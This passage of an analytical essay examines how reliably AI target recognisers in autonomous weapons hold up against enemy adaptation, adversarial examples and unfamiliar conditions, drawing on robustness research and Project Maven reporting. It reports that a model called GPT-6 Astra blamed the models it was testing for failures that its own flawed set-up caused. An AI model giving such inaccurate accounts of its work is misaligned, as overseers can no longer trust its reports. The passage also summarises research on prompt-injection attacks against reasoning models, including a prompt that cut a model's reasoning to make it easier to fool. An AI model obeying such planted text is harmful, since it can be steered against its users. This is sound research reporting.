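Raising the fresh hit rate by 20 points raises the average by less than seven points, because the weapon is fresh only a third of the time. Halving the response time raises the average slightly more. Even a weapon that never missed when fresh would have an average hit rate of only 47%.

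The largest gain in the table comes from raising the countered hit rate, since the weapon is countered two-thirds of the time. Developers can raise it by giving a missile several ways to navigate, as in Storm Shadow, or by giving a drone a heat sensor as well as a camera. A developer who can make only one improvement may do better to add a second sensor than to perfect the first, even though the second might add nothing to the score in a test without countermeasures.

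For fixed hit rates, the average depends only on the ratio between the time the enemy takes to counter the weapon and the time its users take to respond. If AI helps both sides work twice as fast, the enemy counters the weapon in two weeks, its users respond in four, and the average hit rate is still 37%. To benefit from faster software development, one side has to speed up more than the other. If the response never comes, as with Excalibur, the average falls towards the countered rate.

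The model leaves out the gradual spread of real countermeasures, fixes that restore only part of the lost accuracy, and fixes that leave a weapon permanently better than before. It also assumes that crews fire at a constant rate. If they instead fire ten rounds a week while the weapon is fresh and five once the enemy has countered it, their average hit rate rises from 37% to 45%, but they score only 36 hits in 12 weeks instead of 44. Crews may therefore have largely stopped using a weapon even when its hit rate looks respectable.

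Crews can save ammunition this way only if they notice the problem. Artillery observers can see shells landing in the wrong field, but a drone that searches alone and ignores striped trucks may send back no sign that it passed any.

### Do people adapt any better?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that adaptation defeats human operators too. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle paint in 1917 to mislead German submarine officers, who had to judge a ship's speed and heading by eye through a periscope. In Ukraine, jamming cuts drone pilots' radio links, however skilled the pilots are.

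AI guidance was itself partly an answer to that jamming. In a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana, Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that large numbers of drones led armies to invest in jamming. Better jamming, she said, then pushed developers to build drones that could work without a radio link. The large rise in drone hit rates that CSIS reported for terminal guidance was therefore also a result of adaptation, and counting only the gains that opponents later erased would leave it out.

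Kahn notes that Ukraine also responded to jamming by returning to an old technique, connecting drones to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't interrupt. This restored the pilots' control without making the drones more autonomous. Jamming is therefore a reason to find an alternative to radio, but only sometimes to let the weapon choose its own targets.

Developers can also retrain software faster than an army can retrain soldiers, which is the reply's other strong point. Newdick notes that developers can train recognition models rapidly in simulated settings and add data from combat. They can then copy an improved version to thousands of drones, whereas every new pilot has to learn to fly and the Russians have to repaint their trucks one at a time.

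This advantage depends on the skill. Software probably has a large advantage where people need months of practice, as with steering a fast drone into a moving vehicle. But when the enemy changes only a truck's appearance, people may adapt within minutes. An officer can tell a room of drone operators that the enemy is now painting its trucks in stripes, and most will recognise the next one they see. According to Humphreys, the software needs thousands of pictures to learn the same thing.

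Retraining is also only part of the response. Suppose the eight weeks in the model consist of two to notice the problem, two to collect images, one to retrain the software, two to test it and one to install it. If faster computers cut the retraining from a week to a day, the average hit rate rises only from 37% to 38%. Skipping the tests would raise it to 40% if the untested update works. An army under pressure therefore has a reason to skip them, even though each update can introduce new faults.

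Organisations can delay fixes for longer than computers do. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that bureaucracy slowed fixes to their Western weapons. A senior American defence official disputed this, saying that solutions sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, thought many Western companies lacked the urgency of their Russian counterparts. Better AI would not necessarily make companies take complaints from the front seriously any sooner.

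A fair comparison between machines and people therefore has to last longer than one trial. Suppose that human crews hit 50% of targets when their tactics are fresh and 30% once the enemy has adapted, and that each side takes four weeks to respond to the other. The crews would average 40%. The weapon in the model would hit 70% in a trial on its first day, compared with the crews' 50%, but would average only 37% over the full cycle. If its developers could respond in four weeks instead of eight, its average would rise to 45%, above that of the crews.

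## Can recognition systems be trained to resist deliberate deception?

If the truck-hunting drone has to be retrained each time the enemy repaints its trucks, it will always lag behind. Its makers would prefer software that recognises a truck under paint that wasn't in its training data. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem for more than a decade, using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a recogniser fail. They have made recognisers much harder to fool with small changes, though with some loss of accuracy and more computing. But an army can make much larger changes to how a truck looks.

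### Why a tiny change can fool software

A computer stores a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose a simple recogniser multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the photograph a truck if the total is high enough. Small random changes to the numbers hardly move the total, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. But an attacker who knows the weights can choose changes that all push the total the same way. If the weights are equal in size, this moves the total about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as random changes of the same size typically do. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, the factor is about 390.

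To a person, noise chosen by an opponent would look almost the same as random noise. But testing a drone on grainy or randomly noisy images would reveal little about how it handles noise an opponent has chosen.

Real recognisers are more complicated than a weighted sum, and researchers still disagree about the main reason small changes to an image can fool them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. The result still looked like noise to a person. The images that the network confidently put in one class varied in about 3,060 independent directions out of a possible 3,072, whereas real photographs of one class varied in about 10. If a network classifies such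 a wide range of wrong images as cats, a small change to almost any picture is enough to make the network classify it as a cat too.

Across 18 networks, those that accepted a narrower range of images were also harder to fool. This is a correlation, so something else could explain both. Even the most robust networks accepted a far wider range than people would.

### Training on altered images

The main defence is adversarial training. The developer takes a labelled image, uses software to search for the small change that most increases the recogniser's error, and then adjusts the recogniser to give the right label anyway. Repeating this over millions of images amounts to solving:

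minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f is the recogniser, θ stands for the recogniser's adjustable settings and L measures its error. The attacker picks the change δ, from a set of allowed changes S, that makes the error largest, and the developer picks the settings that keep this largest error as small as possible.

The developer has to choose S in advance. In a common test, S includes every change that moves no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) consider the need to choose S in advance the method's basic weakness, because nobody can list every change an attacker might try.

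A typical ten-step search for the worst change also multiplies the computation needed for each round of training by nine, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Training a recogniser to resist deception also usually makes it worse at labelling unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust recognisers with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. The robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, which has larger photographs of 1,000 kinds, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has tiny photographs of 100 kinds.

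Such a loss could be dangerous on a road with few targets. Suppose 1 vehicle in 10 is hostile and adversarial training cuts the drone's accuracy on unaltered vehicles, hostile and civilian alike, from 99% to 91%. The share of vehicles flagged as hostile that are actually civilian would rise from 8% to 47%. The drone would resist altered images better but attack many more civilians when nobody was trying to fool it. A recogniser that distinguishes only a few kinds of vehicle might lose less accuracy than one that has to learn 1,000 kinds.

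Making recognisers robust now reduces their accuracy on unaltered images less than it used to. In Bunzel's figures, robust ImageNet recognisers published in 2019 averaged 63% on these images, and those from 2024 averaged 77%. One robust model did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart.

### Fast gains, then slow ones

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a recogniser still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them within the limit. The public leaderboard RobustBench measures it with a standard set of four attacks and lowers a score if someone finds a stronger attack. These are the best results on CIFAR-10 at the 3% limit:

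| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between 2018 and 2020 but by only 8 over the next four years. Bartoldson and colleagues set a record in 2024 that still stood in April 2026. Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest in an old test. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy is 42.7%.

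Larger models have done better on ImageNet. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 model with about a billion adjustable settings, which its developers trained on about five billion examples. It reached 71% robust accuracy, compared with 62% for the best leaderboard entry in Bunzel's survey. But the ImageNet test only allows changes up to half as large as those allowed in the CIFAR-10 test.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far scale could go by training recognisers of many sizes on different amounts of data. They fitted the results to a formula:

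error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the size of the model and D is the number of training images, so the first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the error that would remain no matter how large they became. The researchers estimated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human accuracy on the same images.

Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computing Bartoldson and colleagues used for their record-setting 2024 model. If better chips and methods together cut the cost tenfold every year, it would still take about nine years to fall to what that model cost. However, the estimate assumes 2024 methods. A better method could change how quickly resistance to deception improves with more computing, and Bartoldson and colleagues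 recommend looking for one.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look stronger than it is when the standard attack is poorly suited to testing it. One entry on RobustBench scored 75.3% against the standard attacks, which would have been a record, but 73.1% against attacks designed for it. Another fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. A third fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers used images altered to fool the model its developers had built it on.

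Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, since a better attack may exist. Zaremba and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said of the field in 2024, "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". The leaderboard shows that this is an exaggeration, but many of the defences in those papers failed once someone designed an attack against them.

An army should expect its enemy to learn how its drones work. Some will crash intact, and the enemy can copy their software and test disguises against it in private. Good average performance offers little protection against this kind of search for weaknesses. In 2023, an amateur beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

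Keeping a model secret gives it some protection against deception, but less than one might hope. Researchers used models they could inspect to create Attack-Bard, a set of 200 altered images, then showed the images to models they could not inspect. A version of OpenAI's o1 that can see images got 46% of them wrong, although the alterations may not have caused all of those errors.

### Buying resistance with time

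Some AI models can reason before they answer, which gives them a defence that doesn't depend on predicting the attack. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while attackers tried to mislead them. In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write anything. Longer reasoning usually made the attacks less successful, and in many tests the success rate fell almost to zero. Human testers needed 11 attempts on average to defeat o1-preview at the lowest reasoning setting and about 23 at the highest.

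Longer reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers who could reword a forbidden request into something arguably harmless succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in smaller models. One model ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time after 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning and about 75% of the time after 16,000. But extra reasoning barely changed how often models refused harmful requests. A weapon could face similar ambiguity about whether a man in a doorway is surrendering, and more reasoning would not clarify a rule its designers had left vague.

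The additional time can be substantial. At 100 tokens a second, 100 tokens take one second and 16,000 take nearly three minutes.

Images proved harder to defend than text. At the longest reasoning setting shown, o1 still got 39% of the Attack-Bard images wrong, compared with 46% at first. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suspected that reasoning helps only if a model can already make some sense of an altered image. They tested three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model answered either at once or after up to 500 tokens of output:

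| Adversarial training | Unaltered images, at once | Unaltered images, with reasoning | Altered images, at once | Altered images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The heavily trained model did as well on altered images as on unaltered ones. Reasoning also helped it most on altered images, raising its score by 11 points, compared with 6.5 for the untrained model. By the researchers' strict standard, the untrained model's gain could have been chance. The attackers had not tailored these images to the three models, so a better-informed opponent would probably cause more errors.

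Adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images both with and without reasoning, and the heavily trained model was more accurate without reasoning than the untrained one was after a lot of it. But the trade-off between speed and accuracy remained, and the heavily trained model lost more points than the untrained one by answering at once. The 11 points it gained from reasoning would take up to five seconds at 100 tokens a second, in which time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 80 metres.

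Opponents can also target the time a model spends reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. They also found that when a model reasoned for unusually long at a given setting, attacks were often more likely to succeed, apparently because the model was stuck in an unproductive loop. A weapon's designers therefore can't assume that an answer is safe because the model reasoned for a long time.

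### Nets, smoke and paint

The standard CIFAR-10 test limits changes in each colour value to 8 points on the 255-point scale, about 3%, but a truck crew painting a white door black could change those values by 200. A net hides a vehicle's outline, smoke removes most of the image, and a decoy is a different object. A recogniser with perfect robust accuracy on RobustBench could fail against all of these, because the test doesn't include them. Even in the laboratory, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing recognisers against several kinds of limited change exposed failures that testing against only one kind had missed.

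In other ways the crew has a harder job than a laboratory attacker, who can adjust every pixel in an image. The crew can alter only its own truck, and the disguise has to work from different angles, at different distances and in changing light. A circling drone may find an angle from which the disguise fails.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) came closer to battlefield conditions by testing 36 vision models on images with masks, altered objects and changes of style, among other things. On average, ten times as much training data cut the attacks' success rate by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large cut it by 13.4%. Larger models help, but the cheap chips in drones limit how large a model can be. Adversarial training made one family of models more robust to changes in structure but not in colour, so it may not help models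 recognise trucks painted in dazzle camouflage.

Training the software on combat footage would expose it to real nets, smoke and decoys. McDonald and colleagues' results suggest that this could also help against similar disguises, since their models resisted attacks better when the altered images were closer to their training data. But the enemy can see which trucks survive and will favour disguises that the footage doesn't contain.

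Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change to an image within a stated limit can alter the recogniser's answer. One such recogniser from 2020 provably classifies 32% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any change within its limit, but it gets only 45% right when the images are unaltered. Another method compares a model's answers on many noisy copies of the same image, so each decision takes more computing. These proofs cover only changes within the stated limit, and nobody has defined a limit that includes every camouflage net, paint scheme and decoy.

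### Several sensors at once

Adding a different kind of sensor forces the enemy to build a more elaborate disguise. In *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an article for the Australian defence website The Forge, Shaza Arif advises armed forces to use independent types of sensor so that an attack on one doesn't disable the whole system. She also warns that tampered data can corrupt a system that combines several sources.

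The benefit depends on how the drone combines its sensors. Suppose its camera flags 90% of objects that look like army trucks, and its heat sensor flags 90% of objects that are as warm as a running truck and 10% of those that are not. Assume that the two sensors' errors are independent. The drone could attack only when both sensors flag an object, or when either one does:

| Object | Camera | Heat sensor | Attacked if both must agree | Attacked if either is enough |
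|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck | 90% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| Army truck under a heat-blocking cover | 90% | 10% | 9% | 91% |
| Decoy without a heater | 90% | 10% | 9% | 91% |
| Decoy with a heater | 90% | 90% | 81% | 99% |

Requiring both sensors to agree stops most unheated decoys from fooling the drone, but it lets the enemy hide a real truck by defeating only one sensor. If a detection by either sensor is enough, hiding a truck is harder, but cheap, unheated decoys work. No rule for combining the two readings can avoid this choice, because the covered truck and the unheated decoy produce the same readings. Only new evidence, such as a radar return or tracks in the mud, could distinguish them.

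Each new sensor can still make deception more expensive. A decoy that has the right shape, heat and radar return may cost so much that the enemy can afford only a few. The drone's makers gain an advantage if adding a sensor costs them less than fooling it costs the enemy. But the sensor also adds weight, and the drone may have to fly closer or wait longer to use it.

### People can be fooled too

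Human operators can be deceived too, and armies used decoys and camouflage against people long before AI. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team to label the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best recogniser. They labelled about 64% correctly on average, and all three did clearly worse than on the unaltered versions.

If people had labelled all the remaining images correctly, they would have scored about 90% overall, compared with 74% for the recogniser. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object. Without those images, people would have scored 96% and the recogniser 79%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The comparison favours people, because the attacker designed the changes to fool the recogniser. An enemy trying to deceive a human operator would choose different changes.

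For a weapon, the more useful result may be that people and the recogniser often made different mistakes. A person checking the recogniser's answers would have caught about two-thirds of its errors, but would have missed those on nearly 300 images where most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the recogniser.

Making recognisers more robust may shift deception towards images that look like the wrong object. When McDonald and colleagues tried to make their heavily trained model classify a football as a cube, the attack worked only by making the ball look like a cube. Such a disguise is harder to make, but one that fools the model may also fool a person.

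People also need time to resist deception. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images designed to fool ordinary recognition systems also fooled people, but only when people had little time to look. Arif calls keeping a human involved one of the main ways to reduce the danger, but notes that it may sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive to commanders.

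## What happens when the battlefield differs from the training data?

A recogniser can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it. Mud can change a truck's appearance as much as paint does. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data they used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use.

The truck-hunting drone could face many such differences. Its unit might move from desert to forest, or snow might fall. The enemy might receive a new model of truck, or the drone's maker might switch to a cheaper camera. Civilians change their behaviour too. If families fleeing a town fill the road with cars, a larger share of the vehicles the drone flags will be civilian, even if it classifies each kind of vehicle as accurately as before.

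General improvements in AI should help more with accidental differences, such as a change in the weather, than with deliberate deception, because an enemy searches for a recogniser's weak points. If unreliability is only temporary, progress should show first in how well recognisers handle accidental differences.

### Wrong but still confident

In a simplified recogniser, a boxy outline and dull paint add points, while a company logo and a clean number plate take them away. The software converts the total, s, into its confidence that the vehicle is military:

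confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A total of 3 gives 95% confidence that a vehicle is an army truck. Suppose the developers check this in summer and find that it is accurate, because of 100 vehicles with a total of 3, 95 are army trucks and five are civilian vans.

In winter, mud covers the vans' logos and number plates and dulls their paint. The 95 army trucks still have a total of 3, but now so do 285 vans. Only 25% of these 380 vehicles are military, yet the software is 95% confident that each one is. It calculates its confidence from the total alone, based on how often vehicles with that total were military on summer roads, and doesn't check whether the road still looks like the training data.

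A new sensor can raise confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose a camera with stronger contrast doubles the points for every clue. A van that used to total 1.5 points, or 82% confidence that it is a target, now totals 3, or 95%. If the drone attacks at 90%, it will now attack a van it would have spared with the old camera.

Objects missing from the training data cause a related problem. Many recognisers choose from a fixed list and make their confidence in all the options add up to 100%. They do this by raising e to the power of each option's score and dividing by the sum of the results. A combine harvester might score −2 as a tank, −5 as a lorry and −6 as a car, a poor match for all three. The software would still assign 94% confidence to "tank", because only the gaps between the scores affect the result.

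### An Air Force test and Project Maven

An experimental US Air Force target recogniser did well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing the scene from a slant, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the software was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident.

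In 2026, Air Force Times reported that these figures came from "real conditions", but Defense One had described a test. Simpson's numbers were rough, and three things changed at once, so the test doesn't show which of them lowered performance. Simpson blamed the training data. Such data is hard to collect because Russian missiles are far harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians are.

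More evidence comes from Project Maven, whose target-finding software the American military has used in several regions. The first versions, used in Somalia, examined drone video frame by frame, so their labels flickered on and off. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says operators found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. After a specialist helped them adjust it, it spotted someone hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven.

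In later tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. These figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The training data came largely from deserts, and Maven did worse elsewhere.

In 2026 Manson told The Wire China that recognition software that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine its detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%, and it couldn't recognise tanks, pick out objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Software that finds at most three objects in ten is of little use, though these percentages may not all measure quite the same thing, and Manson gave no comparable score for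 the desert.

The Americans then collected satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. Suppliers retrained the recognition software on them, and scores began to recover. Kraus reports that by May 2022, about three months into the invasion, the corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine. Three months is quick for a military programme, but Manson points out that armies most want AI's speed in the opening days of a war, when the software may not yet fit the place or the enemy's equipment.

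Since 2023 the Americans have tried to prepare for a war over Taiwan by collecting pictures of Chinese ships. Their software can sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but a drop of sea spray on a drone boat's only lens can interrupt its tracking. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", without giving a percentage. In a separate interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said that automatic target recognition on these drones "has not been successful". Unfamiliar conditions were one reason, but suppliers also delivered software late and had trouble fitting it to different drones.

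*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Colonel Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, argued that using AI in war before it was reliable was the only way to improve it. The war in Ukraine partly supports him, because nobody could have photographed it before it started. But people checked Maven's suggestions while the software was learning. If an autonomous weapon learned this way, its early mistakes would be attacks on the wrong targets. An army could collect many of the same pictures by flying its drones unarmed first.

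### Do better models also do better elsewhere?

The best evidence for the optimists comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on familiar and unfamiliar data. On many datasets, the models that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data, and the two scores fell almost exactly on a line when plotted against each other. This held for old and new kinds of model, for large and small training sets, and throughout training.

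One dataset resembled military reconnaissance imagery. The models learned to classify satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, and the researchers tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, scoring each model only on the region where it did worst. Accuracy on the old images still explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on the new ones.

The line appears after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data)

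Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.87% becomes 3. The numbers a and b describe the change in conditions, and they are roughly the same for every model on the line. If moving the drone to a new region costs 0.8 standard deviations (a = −0.8, b = 1), the results look like this:

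| Accuracy in the old region | Accuracy in the new region | Errors in the new region, compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 58% | 2.6 times as many |
| 97.7% | 88.5% | 5 times as many |
| 99.87% | 98.6% | 10 times as many |

Each improvement in the drone's accuracy in the old region carries over to the new one, as the optimists expect. But the more accurate the drone is in the old region, the more its error rate there understates its error rate in the new one. A buyer who sees about one error in 700 vehicles during testing in the old region would see about one in 70 in the new one.

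The pattern does not hold for some kinds of change. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the original hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate on slides from the new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue, much as two drones might differ in their cameras. A buyer could not have told from the models' scores on the original hospitals which ones would still work at the new one.

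Accuracy on new data can even fall as accuracy on old data rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the training data is noisy and contains many details irrelevant to the answer. If a labeller mistakenly marks a farm lorry as a tank, software that learns to reproduce the mistake has to rely on something else in the picture, perhaps a shadow, which means nothing in another place. Maven's early military volunteers labelled images inconsistently, and some scrawled expletives on them, Manson told The Wire China.

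Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general collection of pictures, had mixed effects in the 2021 experiments. Pretrained models stayed on the same line as the others on the satellite images but followed a different line on wildlife camera photographs. On the hospital slides, pretraining did not restore the pattern.

Developers now pretrain models on far more varied data, so fewer conditions are unfamiliar to the models. Snow, for example, isn't new to a recogniser trained on thousands of pictures of snowy roads. This is a reason to expect fewer failures like Maven's in Ukraine. More varied data helps less with a vehicle the enemy has just introduced or an unusual military sensor, because few pictures of the vehicle or from the sensor exist to train on.

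### Equal scores, unequal work

Even the largest pretrained models can have similar test scores but perform very differently at work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. On these tasks, Fable met 82% of the standard that Epoch expects of its employees and Astra met 65%, so Astra fell short by about twice as much. Neither fully met the standard on any task.

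An earlier round shows why a high score can still mean a failed task. Epoch grades each piece of work against a list of requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that all the work in that round would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that called for judgment. They are also improving, and Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

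These are office tasks from a single organisation, so they aren't direct evidence about vehicle recognition. But an army choosing between two drones with equal test scores faces the same problem as an employer choosing between Astra and Fable. One drone might make twice as many errors as the other on the army's own roads, and the army could only find out by testing both there.

### Do people cope any better with the unfamiliar?

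Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that people also do badly in unfamiliar situations, as the planners in DASH-3 did on problems outside their normal training. In Afghanistan, human mistakes led to an American strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people in October 2015, and a strike on misidentified people that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in August 2021, according to Lawfare.

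Kraus reports that a Maven team member told Manson "the machine can't be worse than a human". Maven's own results of 60% and 84% contradict this as a general rule. The team also claimed that the ten civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone video sooner. Software might well have spotted the children. But the Americans had also misjudged who the people were, and correctly labelling a person and a car does not show whether the driver is an enemy.

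A good test would put people and software in the same unfamiliar place and measure how far each one's accuracy fell. But Maven's scores from the Philippines and Ukraine have no human scores beside them. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team found it hard to compare the two, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy. People might have done badly in Ukrainian snow too, though a soldier who knows what a tank is doesn't need new pictures to recognise one with snow on it.

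People have an advantage over software because they can notice when a scene makes no sense. If the software labels something a rocket launcher and a man is loading straw bales into it, an operator can tell that the label must be wrong, even without having seen that machine before. The Air Force's Luke Cropsey wants to preserve this ability by limiting AI to narrow uses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. In a narrow task, operators still have a good idea of what the answer should look like and can question a strange one.

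Operators don't always question a system's conclusions. One of the friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 was a British Tornado jet, which the American crew fired on after the system classified it as an incoming missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the inquiry blamed several causes, including the way the system classified targets and the rules for firing. One officer using Maven described approving its conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person who approves conclusions this quickly adds little protection when conditions change.

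People can also misunderstand the equipment. Manson told Hendrix that in Afghanistan in 2001, an American team was calling in a strike when its targeting device ran out of power. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own precise location. The team did not notice the change, and the missile hit the Americans.

Unlike simple recognisers, modern language models can reason about odd results, but not dependably. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to finish, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. Hong and colleagues describe how Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own set-up had caused them.

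### Teaching a weapon to hold fire

Developers can train a recogniser to abstain by allowing it to answer "unsure". Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses k points and "unsure" scores nothing. If the recogniser is right with probability p, answering scores p − k(1 − p) points on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If k is 19, p must be above 95%.

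This works as long as the recogniser's confidence is accurate. It would not save the muddy vans, because the software rated each one just over 95% likely to be military. The software had learned which summer pictures were difficult, but its training data contained no winter pictures. Language models have a similar weakness. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer models were hardly better than older ones at identifying their own wrong answers.

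The drone therefore needs a warning that doesn't depend on the same confidence. A separate check could compare each picture with the training data and hold fire if the two are too different, but it would have to be very accurate. Suppose it stops 80% of the 285 muddy vans and also 40% of the 95 army trucks, since they are muddy too. The drone then attacks 57 vans and 57 trucks, so half of its attacks are still wrong. To reduce that to 5% while still attacking 57 trucks, the check could let only three vans through, which means stopping 99% of them.

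*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on Miller and colleagues' finding and uses agreement between models to predict their accuracy on new data. An army could also film a new front, run several recognisers on the footage and count how often they agree, without labelling the vehicles. If agreement fell sharply, the army could keep the drones unarmed until developers had retrained the recognisers. The estimate is reliable only where accuracy itself follows the line, so a change like the one between hospitals could make it unreliable. Recognisers trained on the same summer pictures may also all agree, wrongly, that a muddy van is an army truck.

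Designers can add some warnings without using AI. They can program a drone to hold fire in any region, season or weather it hasn't been tested in. Software can also compare a target with other records. In 2026 an apparent American strike on an elementary school in Iran killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls, according to Lawfare. The military had relied on ageing target databases and missed a note saying that the site was a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking each target against public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

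Rules based on location still depend on how civilians behave. Manson told Bateman that the United States might accept more recognition errors in a marked-off area of sea. The argument is that civilian ships would have had time to leave, so almost everything left would be hostile. But a fishing boat with a broken radio might not know it had to leave. The drone would not detect anything unusual, because the boat would look like any other small vessel in an area where every vessel was presumed hostile.

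A drone that holds fire throughout the winter is harmless but militarily useless, and its commander will be tempted to loosen the check. The easiest way to avoid choosing between a useless drone and a looser check is to let the drone send any picture it doesn't recognise to a person. Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for the Air Force Times article leaves the final decision to an operator. But jamming can cut the link to that operator, and then the drone can only follow the rule its designers gave it for such pictures.

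## How much testing would show that a weapon is reliable enough?

Before an army lets a cut-off drone follow such a rule, it needs evidence that the drone will rarely attack the wrong vehicle. The most direct evidence is a long series of tests in which the drone never makes that mistake. A short calculation gives the number of tests needed, and for low failure rates, running them can take longer than an army at war is willing to wait.

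### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a trial is one encounter between the truck-hunting drone and a civilian vehicle, and a failure is an attack on that vehicle. If the drone fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose n so that a drone with a failure rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect run:

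n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

A drone with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to complete all n trials without a failure. So if the drone does complete them all, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below p. For small p, n is close to 3/p, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
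|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
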